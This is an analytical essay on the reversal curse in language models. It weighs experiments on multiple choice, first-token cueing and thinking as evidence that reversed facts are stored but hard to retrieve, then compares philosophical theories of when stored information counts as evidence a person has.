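Lin and colleagues used celebrities that Berglund and colleagues had invented, thirty with the name first and thirty with the description first. They fine-tuned six chat models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on both sets together. They asked about each celebrity in both directions, with and without multiple-choice options. The wrong options came from the same set as the right one, so a model couldn't score well just by distinguishing names that had followed descriptions in training from names that hadn't. Gemini had scored well that way in the test by Lampinen and colleagues.

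These are the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. A random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time.

| Training order | Question gives | Question asks for | Direction | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | Description | Forward | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description | Name | Reverse | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Description | Name | Forward | 86.1% | 31.4% |
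| Description first | Name | Description | Reverse | 4.9% | 28.1% |

(The open scores measure how many of the right answer's words appear in the response, so a score like 4.9% can come from a few common words.)

The other five models showed the same pattern. After name-first training, all six chose the right name in at least 64.8% of the reversed multiple-choice questions. After description-first training, they scored between 22.3% and 31.4% on multiple-choice questions across both directions. Results were similar for two models with 70 billion parameters and for a second set of facts, about invented novels and their plots.

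In the third row of the table, the model could usually name the person who fit a description but did little better than guessing when that same name was one of four options. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three didn't help. When Lin and colleagues also trained models on multiple-choice questions about other description-first celebrities, the models improved on new questions about those celebrities but stayed near chance on the original questions.

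### Does recall start from names?

Lin and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is probably a problem of poor backward recall. They regard the multiple-choice scores as a counterexample to the claim that models can't understand that A and B are the same. To explain the failures after description-first training, they propose that models answer questions about people by starting from the names and recalling facts about them. This works only if training has taught the model to go from the name to the description.

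One piece of evidence comes from asking four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. Even when the question gave a description and only the options contained names, 70% to 97% of the facts they wrote had a name as their subject. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose Pendleton.

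This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can begin a sentence with a name without having started its recall from that name. By the time the model writes "Xavier Pendleton", it has already picked him from the four options, and it could have done so by starting from the description. Sentences about people also tend to begin with names. Lin and colleagues found that a person's name was the subject in 76.9% of sampled Wikipedia sentences that mentioned someone by name. They suggest that pretraining on such text causes the bias in recall, but it could just teach models to write this way.

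Lin and colleagues also looked for the bias inside the models, combining attention weights with gradients to estimate how much the names and descriptions in a prompt affected the answer. In the middle and later layers, names had more effect than descriptions, whether the names were in the question or among the options. The bias doesn't seem to come from names being shorter. When they invented names of about 22 tokens, slightly longer than the descriptions, the multiple-choice scores still showed the same split between the two training orders.

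### Working forwards from the options

A simpler explanation for the 78.3% is that the options supply A. Suppose the question is who directed "A Journey Through Time", and Daphne Barrington is one of the four names. When the model reads her name, it can recall the forward fact it learned in training, that she directed "A Journey Through Time", and match it to the question. The other three names lead to descriptions that don't match.

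This is inversion by search, with only four candidates. A transformer could plausibly do all four recalls in one pass, since it processes every option before it answers. The model also has to recognise that "Barrington is the director" answers "Who is the director?", but GPT-3 could already do this when the sentence was in its prompt. None of this requires a reversed association. "Poor backward recall" fairly describes the results on open questions, but success with options doesn't show that the model has stored the reversed fact.

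The description-first results help to decide between these explanations. If name-first training stored a reversed association, it would lead from the description to the name. Description-first training gives the model an association in that direction, strong enough to score 86.1% on open questions. Yet the same model scores only 31.4% when choosing from four options. A hidden association in the same direction, too weak to answer open questions, is therefore unlikely to explain the 78.3% score with four options after name-first training.

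After description-first training, the reversed association would instead lead from the name to the description. The name-first results show that models readily use such associations in multiple choice. But when given a name and four descriptions, the model trained description-first scored only 28.1%. It should have scored well above that if its training had also stored the reversed associations, so the result fits the view that they are missing from the weights.

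Lin and colleagues also tried the blank-infilling method of Lv and colleagues, which does give models reversed associations. After name-first training with this method, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score on open-ended reverse questions rose from 0.3% to 92.1%, but its score on multiple-choice versions of the same questions fell from 64.8% to 55.2%. The 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The training differed in other ways, so the fall may not mean much, but adding a reversed association didn't improve recognition.

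Forward recall alone can't explain all four multiple-choice scores. In the last row of the table, the options are descriptions, and the model had learned to go from descriptions to names. It could have recalled the name that went with each option and matched it to the name in the question, but it scored 28.1%. To explain this, we also need the proposal that models recall facts from names and not from descriptions. Together, the two ideas fit all four scores. But Lin and colleagues proposed the bias towards names to explain these same scores, and the independent evidence for it is limited.

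When the models wrote down a fact before answering, their scores changed in ways that mostly fit this combined explanation. After name-first training, three of the four models chose the right description at least 96% of the time when the question gave the name, up from between about 65% and 68%. They had only one name to recall from, and could then compare what they had written with the options. When the question gave the description, all four models did worse. For example, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fell from 70.3% to 48.9%. This may be because a model that starts its sentence with a name has to pick one of the four names, and can then copy the description from the question even if it belongs to someone else.

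After description-first training, three of the models improved from less than 30% to between 42% and 48% on questions that gave the description. Ordinary multiple choice had therefore failed to detect an association that the models had. A low score on such a test shows that an association is missing only if we also know that the model can use associations of that kind in multiple choice.

Forward recall could also explain the multiple-choice results that Calderon and colleagues cite as evidence of blocked retrieval, because a model can use the same forward fact to answer both forward and reverse questions. After name-first training in Lin and colleagues' experiment, five of the six models did slightly better on reverse multiple-choice questions than on forward ones, but none of them scored above 4% on the open reverse questions.

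### Did the models only learn which items go together?

A model might also choose the right name because it learned that the name and description appear together in the training texts, without learning that one describes the other. Lin and colleagues point out that this explanation doesn't fit the description-first results. Names and descriptions appeared together just as consistently in that set, but the models still did little better than guessing.

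Co-occurrence might still play a part if the link runs only from the name to the words that came after it. Given the name, the model would then vaguely recall "underwater symphony", but not that this person composed it. When the options come from four unrelated people, a vague link is enough to pick the right one.

One way to rule out forward recall is to show the model only the description, without the answer options, and compare the probabilities it gives to each name. The model then can't recall anything from a name before giving it a probability. Berglund and colleagues essentially ran this test when they compared the right name with random names, and the right name was no more likely than the random ones. But without the options, this is no longer a recognition test, so it could miss a reversed association that becomes active only when the model sees the name.

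A better control would keep the options visible but stop the model from recalling facts about them. Researchers could run the prompt through a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, record the hidden states at the option names, and paste these into the fine-tuned model at every layer. The fine-tuned model could still identify the options, but these hidden states would not trigger recall of the facts it had learned about them.

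The training texts would also have to change to separate a learned fact from co-occurrence. Each text could describe two people, giving both names before both descriptions and stating clearly which description belongs to whom. Each name would then appear equally often with its own description and with the other person's. If both people are among the four options, the three explanations make different predictions:

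| Explanation | Ordinary options | Options with learned recall removed |
|---|---|---|
| Forward recall | The model picks the right person | The model guesses among all four |
| Reversed association | The model picks the right person | The model still picks the right person |
| Co-occurrence | The model can't choose between the two people from the text | The model still can't choose between them, or guesses among all four |

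Pasting in hidden states could disrupt the model in other ways. To test for this, the researchers should also put the relevant fact in the prompt and check that the model can still choose the right option.

### Supplying only the first token

Multiple choice shows a model the whole answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) put only the first token of the right answer at the start of a model's response and let the model continue. They call this first-token cueing. It is similar to helping someone who can't quite recall a word by giving them its first sound, which often works. First-token cueing can't be used to improve a model's answers in practice, because someone has to know the right answer already.

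They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three collections of English trivia and search questions. They left single-token answers out of their main results because the cue would have been the whole answer. The cue corrected 21.6% to 48.6% of each model's errors. It also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, but every model's accuracy rose overall. Starting the response with a random token instead made all 16 models less accurate.

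These gains don't show that the models had stored the answers. Someone who never knew which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could still guess Paris if told that it starts with "P". Sok and colleagues therefore designed a crossed-cue control to test whether a model recognises the right start or only uses the information in it.

They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places. In separate runs, they gave the model each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer. Each token was therefore the right start for one question and the wrong start for the other, which cancels out any tendency of a particular token to produce confident continuations. They used only questions for which the right start was not among the model's likely candidates, and compared cases in which the model had given the two starts about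 equal probability.

If the cue only narrowed down the possibilities, a model should continue the right and wrong starts with equal confidence. The four models in this test were more confident after the right start on 60.0% to 66.7% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Both starts changed the models' answers about equally often, so the difference was in how confidently the models continued. When Sok and colleagues used this confidence to choose between the two starts, Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 15.3% to 25.3%. Always giving it the right start raised accuracy to 30.1%.

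The models could rarely use this ability to find the answer by themselves. Sok and colleagues also had Llama-3.1 8B answer each question 36 times, starting with a different character each time. At least one of the answers was right for 64.2% of the questions, but selecting the answer with the highest probability under the model raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. When the model's original answer began with the wrong character, the model usually assigned that start a higher probability than the right one.

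This is good evidence that models sometimes hold information about an answer that they don't produce. But Sok and colleagues didn't test reverse queries separately or sort their questions by the order in which training texts state the facts. They mention the reversal curse only as related work. Their results therefore support the idea that retrieval can be blocked, but don't show that blocked retrieval causes the reversal curse.

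Using the same method on reverse queries would also have the same problem as multiple choice. If the question is who composed *Abyssal Melodies* and the cue is "Uriah", the model may recall forwards from "Uriah" to the symphony and become more confident because the two match. The crossed-cue control wouldn't detect this, since the wrong name would lead to a different description.

Researchers could avoid the problem by inventing people who share a first name. They could create twenty people called Uriah, each with a different surname and description, and train a model on texts that always put the name first. They would then give the model one of the descriptions, start its answer with "Uriah", and see whether it produced the right surname. The first name alone wouldn't identify which of the twenty descriptions to recall, and a random guess among the surnames would be right 5% of the time.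 A much higher score would be evidence of a reversed association, because the cue wouldn't include the surname.

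## Does thinking give current models access to reversed facts?

Unlike multiple choice and first-token cueing, thinking doesn't show the model any part of the answer. If a model fails a reverse query when it answers immediately but succeeds after thinking, the answer must have come from its weights. That would be good evidence for blocked retrieval, unless the model found the answer through inversion by search.

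Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps large commercial models recover reversed facts about the real world, and this is an important part of their case that reversed facts are stored but out of reach.

### Real facts from Wikipedia

The researchers took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Each fact links two items in the order the page mentions them. For example, the page about the Scottish band Love and Money says that three former members of Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The forward question asks for the bassist, and the reverse question asks for the band. Each question came in two wordings, one close to the page's and one more casual. The researchers used Google Search to filter out questions with more than one right answer.

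They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI with and without thinking, sampling eight answers to each question. The newest, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2, already have successors, but no one seems to have published reversal tests of those.

A fact counted as encoded if the model could complete the original text, and as known only if the model also passed the open questions in both directions. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro encoded but didn't know 25.8% of the facts, and GPT-5 encoded but didn't know 33.7%. (The paper's introduction gives these as 25–33%.) With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%.

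The larger models failed only on the reverse questions for 40–50% of the facts they didn't know, and failed in both directions for another 15–30%. Differences in wording had no significant effect.

The table shows GPT-5's results for the facts it had encoded. The last two rows follow from the first two by arithmetic.

| | Forward questions | Reverse questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known without thinking | 82.9% | 74% | 9 points |
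| Added by thinking | 12 points | 19 points | |
| Known with or without thinking | About 95% | About 93% | 2 points |
| Share of failures that thinking fixed | About 70% | About 73% | |

Thinking cut the gap from 9 points to 2. It fixed about the same share of reverse failures as forward ones, and the gap shrank because there were more reverse failures to fix. The similar shares could mean that both kinds of failure have the same cause, which would support blocked retrieval, since the forward failures involve facts that GPT-5 demonstrably stored. But thinking could also fix similar shares of two different problems, and we can't tell from these percentages how the model reached its answers.

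The gap also narrowed in most of the other models. The main exceptions were Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in thinking and were only prompted to reason step by step.

### Encoded in which direction?

The encoding tasks run only forwards, so the figures of 95% and 98% don't measure how many reversed associations the models had stored. Calderon and colleagues made no reverse version because the page's text often contains the answer, frequently as its title. That is a sensible reason, but without a reverse test we can't tell whether a model that fails a reverse question has stored the association or lacks it.

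Looking only at encoded facts might favour the forward questions, because the encoding tasks have the same answers. But when the researchers included all the facts, reverse questions were still harder and thinking still narrowed the gap. The pattern also held when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. The gap between forward and reverse questions is therefore probably real, but these checks don't show what causes it.

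Their direct argument for a stored link is that a model without one should struggle with reverse questions in any format. On multiple-choice questions, nine models did better in the reverse direction than in the forward one, and the other four did about equally well in both. But a model could also get this result by recalling forward facts about each option and choosing the option that matches the question.

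### Why invented facts give such different results

GPT-5 scored 74% on reverse questions without any thinking, far above the near-zero scores that Berglund and colleagues and Ma and colleagues found after training models on invented facts stated in one order.

Model size can't explain all of this difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model in the Wikipedia study that did no worse on reverse questions than on forward ones. But Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned the same model on facts about invented celebrities in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, and it failed on the reverse questions even with 16 attempts at each.

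The most likely reason is that Gemini's pretraining data contained many of the Wikipedia facts in both orders. The researchers labelled each question as forward or reverse based on a single paragraph, but other texts may mention the same two items in the opposite order. For instance, a page about Friends Again might say that the band's former members later formed Love and Money.

Suppose GPT-5 does equally well in both directions when its training text had both orders of a fact, and otherwise never answers the reverse question correctly without thinking. To score 82.9% forwards and 74% in reverse, it would need to have seen roughly 89% of the facts in both orders (74 divided by 82.9). That is plausible for facts from Wikipedia, but outsiders can't check it without the training data. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* similarly notes that the effect of word order is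 difficult to isolate in models trained on web text.

The reverse questions also contain extra clues. One fact in the Wikipedia study is that the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Other films may have premiered there too, so the reverse question asks which film *directed by Paola Cortellesi* premiered there. A model might identify the film from the director's name without using the fact about the festival.

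Popularity could matter for the same reason. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without thinking, it knew 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are stored but hard to recall. However, knowing a fact includes answering the reverse questions. Rare facts appear in fewer texts, so they are less likely to have appeared in both orders. Some of the rare facts counted as stored but hard to recall may therefore be missing their reversed association. If so, the accuracy gap between forward and reverse questions should be wider for rare facts than for popular ones.

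The controlled studies also have a weakness, since fine-tuning on a few dozen facts might store them differently from pretraining on the web. But Allen-Zhu and Li included their invented facts in pretraining and still found almost no reversal, so the failure isn't just an effect of fine-tuning. Their models were much smaller than GPT-5, so this result doesn't settle what happens in the largest models.

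### Three explanations for the gains

Calderon and colleagues consider three ways thinking could improve a model's answers. It could make the answers more varied, so that one of several attempts happens to be right. It could let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it could help the model retrieve a fact it has stored, which is the explanation they favour.

They make a good case against variety as the main cause. More varied answers would make a model more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts, but wouldn't make it right nearly every time. In the models trained to think, thinking improved both measures. In the Gemma 3 models with 4 billion parameters or more, the prompt to reason step by step made at least one right answer more likely but made the models less consistent, as variety would.

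Their case against inference is less secure. By inference they mean working out an answer from other stored facts. A model might reason, for example, that Oasis came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club, and that Oasis therefore played its first gig there. This could work whether or not the model had encoded the fact in question. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but didn't know, and at most about 20% of those they hadn't encoded. (The paper puts the lower range at 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another.)

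They acknowledge that inference could explain some of this difference, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would reason from. They favor retrieval as the explanation because the facts they tested can be recalled in one step, without a chain of reasoning.

Inversion by search fits all this evidence, though it is not one of their three explanations. Suppose a model has to name the band that Bobby Paterson formed with members of Friends Again. It can think of Scottish bands from the 1980s, recall who founded each, and stop when it recalls Paterson as a founder of Love and Money. This works only if the model can recall Paterson from the band's name, so it should work much better for encoded facts. Search can also make the model more consistent, because checking each band helps it reject the wrong ones on every attempt.

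The argument from simplicity doesn't rule out search either. A model can get from a band to its bassist in one step, but without a reversed association, finding the bassist's band can take one step for each band the model considers.

The comparison between encoded and unencoded facts also combines the two directions, because it counts a fact as known only if the model answers both the forward and the reverse questions correctly. When the model thinks, it could therefore be retrieving stored facts for forward questions and searching for answers to reverse ones.

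Sok and colleagues found that thinking and first-token cues tend to help with the same questions. The cue corrected about 60% of the errors that thinking could also correct, but only 27–34% of the rest. Sok and colleagues treat success with thinking as a sign that the model had encoded the fact. Calderon and colleagues instead measure encoding without thinking, because a model can sometimes reason its way to a fact it hasn't stored. The same caution should apply when a model recalls a reversed fact only after thinking.

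### How thinking helps with simple questions

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how thinking helps. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with thinking on or off, on two sets of 1,000 mostly simple factual questions. With thinking on, all three models were more likely to find the right answer at least once in up to 100 attempts. In some cases, thinking nearly doubled the share of questions they could answer.

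Part of the gain comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. On one set, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and no amount of filler matched real thinking.

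The rest seems to come from what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini had recalled while thinking, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the remaining facts in the prompt with thinking switched off. These facts helped more than filler text of similar length. For example, Gemini couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking. While thinking, it listed all ten kings and answered correctly. It also answered correctly with thinking off when given its list without the statement that identified the tenth king. The researchers call this factual priming and compare it to how thinking of one concept makes related ones easier for people to recall.

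We would expect priming if retrieval were blocked, because related facts would act as the missing cue. But the researchers removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear in another fact on the list. In that case, the model would partly be recognizing the answer rather than recalling it. The researchers also report that the models' thinking often lists candidate answers, which is how a search would begin.

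The filler result is harder to explain by search, since a model that writes only "Let me think." isn't writing down any candidates, though it could still be comparing them internally. More importantly, the study didn't separate forward questions from reverse ones, so it's unclear whether filler helps with reversal.

### Thinking about invented celebrities

Chaudhry and colleagues tested thinking on facts whose order in the fine-tuning data they controlled. The data covered 120 invented celebrities: 30 in both orders, 30 with only the description first, and 60 with only the name first. They also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to write random names from the full list, without descriptions, so that it could produce any of them.

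They then used 30 of the name-first celebrities to train the model to think about reverse queries. They started with a few worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens thinking that leads to right answers. To test the model, they gave it descriptions of the other 30 name-first celebrities and asked for their names.

Thinking raised accuracy well above chance, but accuracy on a single attempt was still low and well below what Gemini achieved with all the training texts in its prompt. More attempts helped, although they had not helped the fine-tuned model without thinking.

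The paper's successful example is a clear case of inversion by search. When asked which free-diver swam with the mythical Kraken, Gemini went through more than twenty other celebrities, recalling what each was known for and rejecting them one by one. It rejected Uriah Hawthorne, for instance, because he was a composer. When it reached Dominic Mullins, it recalled that he was the free-diver, then went through several more people before giving his name.

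Gemini also made mistakes during the search. It credited two people with writing the same series of mystery novels and two with unearthing the same ancient city, although each description was supposed to fit only one person. Such errors can make a model reject the right candidate or accept a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues found that false facts make thinking less reliable in general. On one set of questions, 71.1% of answers were right when every fact the model recalled was true, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this difference exists because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

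Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that thinking doesn't let Gemini invert a fact directly, and that it succeeds by proposing names and checking them. This fits the absence account, but Gemini had learned to search from the worked examples, which a second model wrote. That model was told to recall only facts whose main subject was whatever it was thinking about, so when asked who did B, it was not allowed to recall that "A did B". It was also told to guess and check if it couldn't find the answer otherwise. Gemini's searches may therefore reflect this training more than the structure of its memory.

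Reinforcement learning partly offsets this, because it rewarded Gemini for right answers, not for following the instructions. If Gemini had a quick, direct way to get the answer, it could have learned to use it. But the worked examples had already steered it towards search, so it may rarely have tried anything else.

The size of the list probably matters too. A model can feasibly search through 120 names, but not through the 100,000 people in Allen-Zhu and Li's study. Chaudhry and colleagues note that the models in that study still failed when they could write out intermediate steps.

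Another experiment in the same paper helps explain why thinking works so well on real facts. It used invented categories, some of which a model could link in reverse by combining other facts, while others required a direct inversion. When the model could combine other facts, thinking helped much more than training on extra text with inferences written out. On direct inversions of facts from a separate dataset, not used in the training to think, thinking did better than the extra text but much worse than putting the facts in the model's prompt. Real people, bands and films are usually linked by many other facts that a model could combine, so GPT-5's recovery of reversed Wikipedia facts doesn't show that it would recover an arbitrary pairing.

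### Telling a search from a stored link

The order in which names come up could reveal a stored link even in a model that searches. If the weights contain no reversed association, Dominic Mullins should be no more likely to come up early when the question describes the free-diver than when it describes someone else. If his name consistently came up sooner when the question was about him, the description must have made it more likely before the model checked it. One published example can't show this, especially as the researchers chose it because it succeeded. But they could measure it across all their test questions by comparing each name's position when it is the answer with its position when it isn't. For real facts, the comparison would be weaker evidence of a stored link, because a question about a Manchester club makes any Manchester band more likely.

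Researchers could also train one copy of a model on name-first facts about 100 people and another on facts about 10,000, make sure that both recall their facts equally well forwards, and then ask reverse queries with the same limit on thinking. If the models find answers by searching through the people they know, the one with the longer list should succeed much less often, whereas if they use a stored link, the longer list should reduce accuracy far less, as it does for forward recall.

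A useful further test would have the model write only filler, such as "Let me think.", before answering. If it reversed arbitrary facts, it couldn't have relied on a written search. If the amount of filler it needed also didn't grow with the number of people, an internal search would be unlikely too.

For real facts, researchers could read what the models write to check whether they are searching through candidates. If they are, lists of candidates should be more common before right answers to reverse questions than before right answers to forward ones. Researchers would also have to remove the candidates from the text, let the model answer again, and see whether it still succeeds, because the text doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models left out necessary steps or wrote steps that didn't match their actual reasoning.

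These tests should include models that haven't been trained to search. But if such a model failed, that would be only weak evidence that the reversed association is missing. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models trained to think and concluded that they don't do their best thinking by default when recalling facts. Training could improve this, so a model without this training might fail to reach a reversed association that it could learn to retrieve.

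## When does stored information count as evidence one has?

Suppose a user asks a model who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and the model replies that nobody knows. If training stored no path from the title to the name, this may be the best answer the model could give on its evidence. If training stored a path that the model can't use, it is less clear whether the model ignored evidence or lacked it, because that depends on what it takes to have evidence.

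Philosophers have worked on this question mainly because of evidentialism, the view that a person is justified in believing something exactly when the evidence they have supports it. Evidentialists therefore need a rule for which stored information counts as evidence a person has. They wrote their rules for people, and a language model may not meet all the requirements, such as having a mind or knowing anything. Any conclusion that a model has a piece of evidence under one of these rules therefore holds only if the model meets the rule's other requirements.

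### In mind, in memory or within reach

The strictest rule comes from Richard Feldman's *Having Evidence* (1988). As Perrine (2018) explains in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession*, Feldman starts with everything a person has stored in mind, including beliefs that the person isn't thinking about. The evidence that the person has is the part of this that is both available and acceptable. Acceptable means, roughly, in good standing as a reason, and Feldman says little more about it. Information is available only while the person is thinking of it. (Tulving and Pearlstone used "available" for anything in storage, so Feldman's word is closer to what they called "accessible".)

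Perrine objects that Feldman's view leaves people with too little evidence. Someone in a dreamless sleep still knows that she has a brother. Evidentialists hold that knowledge requires justification, which depends on the evidence one has, but for Feldman the sleeper has no evidence. Feldman could reply that she knows it only in a dispositional sense. Perrine answers that if this is a way of knowing, she has knowledge without justification, and if it isn't, she doesn't know that she has a brother.

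Feldman also rejected the opposite extreme, the view that all the information in a person's memory is evidence they have. Kevin McCain rejected it too, and Perrine retells his example. Sara, who is in her thirties, has a memory that it rained on 3 March when she was three, but she would need years of training and therapy to recall it. McCain finds it implausible that she is now justified in believing that it rained that day.

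On the wide view, stored information can also remove a belief's justification. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism*, a man heard reliable testimony fifteen years ago that the newscaster Mick Stuppagin is nearly always wrong. The testimony is still in his memory, but he can't recall it. When someone asks about Mick, he concludes that Mick is reliable, because most newscasters are. On the wide view, his belief is unjustified, even if he has thought about it as carefully as he can.

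Many philosophers prefer a view in between, on which a person has whatever evidence is easily available to them on reflection. But it is hard to say what counts as easily available. McCain requires the person to be disposed to bring the information to mind when considering the question. Perrine offers a counterexample in which Ray, a racist, is also an expert on child development. Ray's own studies support one of his beliefs about children of a certain race, and he could summarise them if asked, but when he considers why the belief is true he thinks only of his prejudices. Perrine argues that the studies are still part of Ray's evidence.

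This suggests that being able to recall something by reflecting is enough, but Perrine thinks this requires too much of some people. Hal can't follow a train of thought, yet he remembers his visits to his sister's house whenever someone asks where she lives. A language model does nothing until it receives a prompt, so if it had to start reflecting by itself, even the forward facts it recalls perfectly wouldn't count as its evidence.

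In *Internalism Exposed* (1999), Alvin Goldman argued against a broader family of views using two facts about memory. At any moment, nearly all of a person's beliefs are stored, so the person's conscious states don't seem to justify them. People have also forgotten the evidence for many of their justified beliefs. In a later example that Beddor recounts in *Prospects for Evidentialism*, a man called Ichabod forms a belief on excellent evidence, then gradually forgets the evidence but keeps the belief. Goldman thinks Ichabod could still be justified.

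Ichabod's case shows at most that a belief can stay justified without the evidence that first supported it. It doesn't show that unreachable information is evidence, because his forgotten evidence is gone. Similarly, a model may retain a fact without retaining the text it learned the fact from. Beddor also reports Goldman's suggestion that people have a proposition as evidence if they are justified in believing it without inferring it from something else.

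### Evidence as knowledge

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) instead equates a person's evidence with everything the person knows. Williamson defends the equation again in *E = K, but what about R?* He argues that evidence serves three purposes. It rules out hypotheses inconsistent with it, it is what a good hypothesis explains, and it is what we take as given when we work out how probable a hypothesis is. Only true propositions can serve all three purposes reliably, and the ones a person can use for them are the ones the person knows.

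On this theory, evidence doesn't have to be in mind, and people can't always tell what evidence they have. Williamson describes an animal that searches its memory for a piece of information and gives up if no signal comes within five minutes. While it waits, it can't know that the information is missing, even if it is. Similarly, a model's failure to answer doesn't show whether the fact was stored.

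Williamson's theory requires evidence to be true, so it is hard to apply to reversal curse experiments that use invented people. Uriah Hawthorne doesn't exist, so nobody can know what he composed, and a model trained on a claim about his work doesn't have that claim as evidence in either direction. The theory applies more directly to real facts, such as the name of Tom Cruise's mother, though outsiders seldom know in which order the training text gives the two names.

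Zardini (2017) argues in *K ⊈ E* that someone can know a thing without having it as evidence, and so rejects part of the equation of knowledge with evidence. If he is right, showing that a model knows a reversed fact would not be enough to show that it has the fact as evidence.

### A conclusion never drawn

The question is easier to answer when a fact is missing than when it is stored but out of reach. Suppose a woman knows that the library closes at noon on Wednesdays and that today is Wednesday, but has never put these facts together. At two o'clock she sets off to return a book. She has good evidence that the library is closed, but she doesn't have the fact that it is closed as evidence for anything else, such as that her friend who works there is free for lunch.

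On any of these accounts, she can be said to lack the evidence that the library is closed, because she isn't thinking that it is closed, has no such belief in memory, and doesn't know it. Likewise, if the reversed fact counts as a separate piece of information, a model with no reversed association doesn't have that fact as evidence.

The model might still have evidence *for* the reversed fact, though the accounts differ on this. For Williamson, a claim's probability on someone's evidence is its probability given everything they know. The forward fact entails the reversed one, so if a model knows the forward fact, the reversed fact has probability 1 on its evidence, even if the model can't work it out.

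In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) require a reasoner who has a premise to also see what follows from it. In one example, a teaching assistant and a beginner in logic look at a sentence that both know to be true. The assistant sees at once that certain other sentences follow from it, so she is justified in believing them. The beginner can't see this, so he isn't justified, although he has the same premise. GPT-3 was like the assistant when the forward fact was in its prompt, since it could then reverse the fact almost without error. But an ordinary reverse query doesn't include the forward fact.

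Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) helps classify what such a model has. A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds, even when thinking about something else. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief on considering the matter. Most adults would believe that 47 × 36 is 1,692 if they worked it out, but few already have that belief in memory. They could easily reach the answer, yet we wouldn't ordinarily count it among their evidence before they do the calculation.

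A stored reversed association would be the counterpart of a dispositional belief, while the ability to find A through inversion by search is more like a disposition to believe. Once Gemini's search reached Dominic Mullins, the model had written his name and could use it as a premise, but this doesn't show that it had the reversed fact as evidence when it was asked the question. Text that a model writes must also be acceptable to count as evidence, and some of what Gemini wrote during that search was false.

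Audi also suggests that a belief can go straight into memory without the person ever having it in mind. The fine-tuned models of Berglund and colleagues had never produced the reversed facts, but on Audi's view they could still have stored them.

### A name on the tip of the tongue

It is harder to say whether someone has a piece of evidence when they have stored it but temporarily can't recall it. A man at a party hears that the raffle winner's surname has eight letters. He has known the woman opposite him for years, but her surname, Kowalska, is on the tip of his tongue. Her surname has eight letters, which makes it more likely that she won, but it is unclear whether he has this evidence before he recalls the name.

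Suppose a man can't think of a woman's name. Feldman's 1988 view implies that he doesn't have the name as evidence, and the wide view implies that he does. If evidence is what reflection makes easily available, the answer depends on how long he needs to recall the name and whether he needs help. On Williamson's theory, it depends on whether he still knows the name. The man would probably say that he knows it but can't think of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* notes that some philosophers regard remembering as simply a way of knowing.

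Williamson discusses a related case in “Knowledge and belief” (2015), which MIT excerpts. Kerry once read a good history of China and has forgotten doing so. In a quiz, the right answers come to her from her memory of the book, but she takes them for random guesses. Williamson suggests that she may know and believe these things unconsciously. If so, someone could have evidence without realising it.

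But Kerry's memories do produce her answers, while a reversed association that stays inactive whenever someone asks a reverse query would not. In the same essay, Williamson writes that knowing a fact makes it available as a reason to act on. If the reversed fact can never serve as such a reason, that counts against calling the association knowledge. Stich, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, distinguishes beliefs, which are accessible to consciousness and combine freely with other beliefs in reasoning, from other states that help to produce them. An inactive association wouldn't combine with anything, so on Stich's test it could be stored information without being a belief.

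For a model, whether the reversed fact counts as evidence it has also depends on what it takes to remove the block on retrieving it. The table shows whether the model has this evidence when it receives the question, on the assumption that the reversed association is stored.

| Evidence one has is ... | Thinking retrieves the fact | Only further training or a probe reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| What is currently in mind (Feldman, 1988) | Not until the model retrieves it | No, if the fact stays inactive |
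| Everything in memory | Yes | Yes |
| What reflection makes easily available | Yes, if thinking counts as easy reflection | No |
| What one knows (Williamson) | Yes, if one can know a fact before recalling it | Only if one can know a fact that never affects one's answers |
| What one is justified in believing without inference (Goldman) | Yes, if keeping a fact in memory can justify it | Yes, on the same condition |

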